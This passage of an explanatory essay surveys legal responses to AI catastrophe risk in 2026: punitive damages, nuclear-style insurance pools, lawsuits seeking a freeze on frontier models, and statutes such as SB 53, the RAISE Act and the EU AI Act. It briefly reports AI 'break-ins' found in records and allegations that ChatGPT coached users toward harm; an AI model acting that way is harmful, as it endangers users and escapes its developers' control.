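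The break-ins of 2026 are obvious cases for this idea, but applying it to them would be difficult. A judge would have to estimate how much evidence each one gave about the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a break-in caused $1 million of damage, that would normally limit the penalty to $9 million. Legislatures would probably have to authorise the far larger sums that Weil's proposal requires.

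Very large penalties could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Anthropic might have searched its old records less eagerly if each break-in it discovered could cost it $100 billion. A court or legislature could reduce this problem by setting much lower penalties for developers that report accidents promptly and much higher ones for those that conceal them.

Weil would also require insurance, for which nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, which raises total coverage to about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to watch each other's precautions.

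However, the Act also limits what the nuclear industry has to pay, and the Fukushima accident of 2011 cost many times more than $16 billion. The limit in effect subsidizes the industry's largest risks. An AI pool with a limit would have the same flaw, but insurers might be unwilling to cover a pool without one. Insurance could work well for a large power cut or bank failure, but no fund could compensate for the loss of most of humanity.

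### Asking a court to stop them

Some plaintiffs want courts to act before a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

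The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers. They must also show that they lost something themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they claim they had to divert resources from other work. That argument is plausible, because California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about a medical association.

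The complaint also cites a California law that bars developers from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This closes one version of the responsibility gap in court, but the plaintiffs must still prove that the companies acted unlawfully.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Amodei, Musk and Altman on the danger of catastrophe, and CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes its claim that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". Executives' warnings can help prove that they foresaw the danger. But if courts punish companies for such warnings, executives may give fewer of them.

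A freeze would bind five leading American developers at once but not Chinese companies. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for models that are better at some tasks and worse at others. The order would also cover a more capable model even if it were demonstrably safer. As of mid-November, the case had just begun, and no court had ruled on the plaintiffs' request.

States have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the motion was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure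 they are aligned with human values.

More conventional cases may get further because they concern people who have already been hurt. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida also wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. In September, people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that they accuse executives of putting the company's public image before public safety. If the plaintiffs win, the judgments will help define reasonable care for a chatbot but may offer little guidance on how a developer should test a model that can run its own research.

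### When a promise becomes law

Statutes can spare judges some of this guesswork by stating in advance what a developer must do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own framework, so in California these frameworks are no longer just voluntary promises.

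SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it could penalise a company that kept such a pledge on its website and secretly ignored it.

Vague wording can make even this limited duty hard to enforce, and a developer that writes its own rules can benefit from the vagueness. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required for that model and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

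The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. But a violation can have consequences beyond the fine. Delaware law doesn't let directors knowingly break the law for profit, so their discretion to balance interests would not protect them if they did. A proven violation could also help an injured person show negligence.

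New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires faster reports of safety incidents. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omitted the ban. Illinois's law adds an independent audit, which can reveal whether a company broke the commitments in its framework but cannot make weak commitments stricter.

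The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents, whatever their own policies say. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and it can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. A public authority, and not only a company's board, can therefore stop a profitable release, at least in Europe.

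The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so the most it could be fined in 2026 was about $138 million. The limit will be more than ten times higher in 2027 because the company's revenue has grown so fast. Even so, $138 million is small compared with the tens of billions a delay could cost, so a company that cared only about profit would worry more about losing access to European customers.

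### Who bears the cost of regulation

Critics object that rules like these favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be about 0.015 percent of revenue for a company earning $68 billion, but 2 percent for one earning $500 million. California reduces this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models exceed a threshold of computing power.

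Compulsory insurance is harder to reconcile with competition, because a new company would usually pay more for cover or fail to find it. But a small developer with a dangerous model has even less money than Anthropic to compensate its victims. Exempting that developer would help competition by making strangers bear more of its risk. A fairer exemption would depend on what the model can do, so a start-up making a harmless translation tool would pay nothing.

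The other objection is that caution can also cause deaths. Economists estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear plants caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as power stations burned more coal. AI regulation could do similar damage if it kept a useful medical model away from patients for years.

This objection is weak against rules that require developers to publish frameworks or report incidents, because those rules need not delay a safe model. It is much stronger against the freeze that the advocacy groups want. But even under a freeze, hospitals and researchers could keep using every model already on sale, and most organisations have barely begun to use them.
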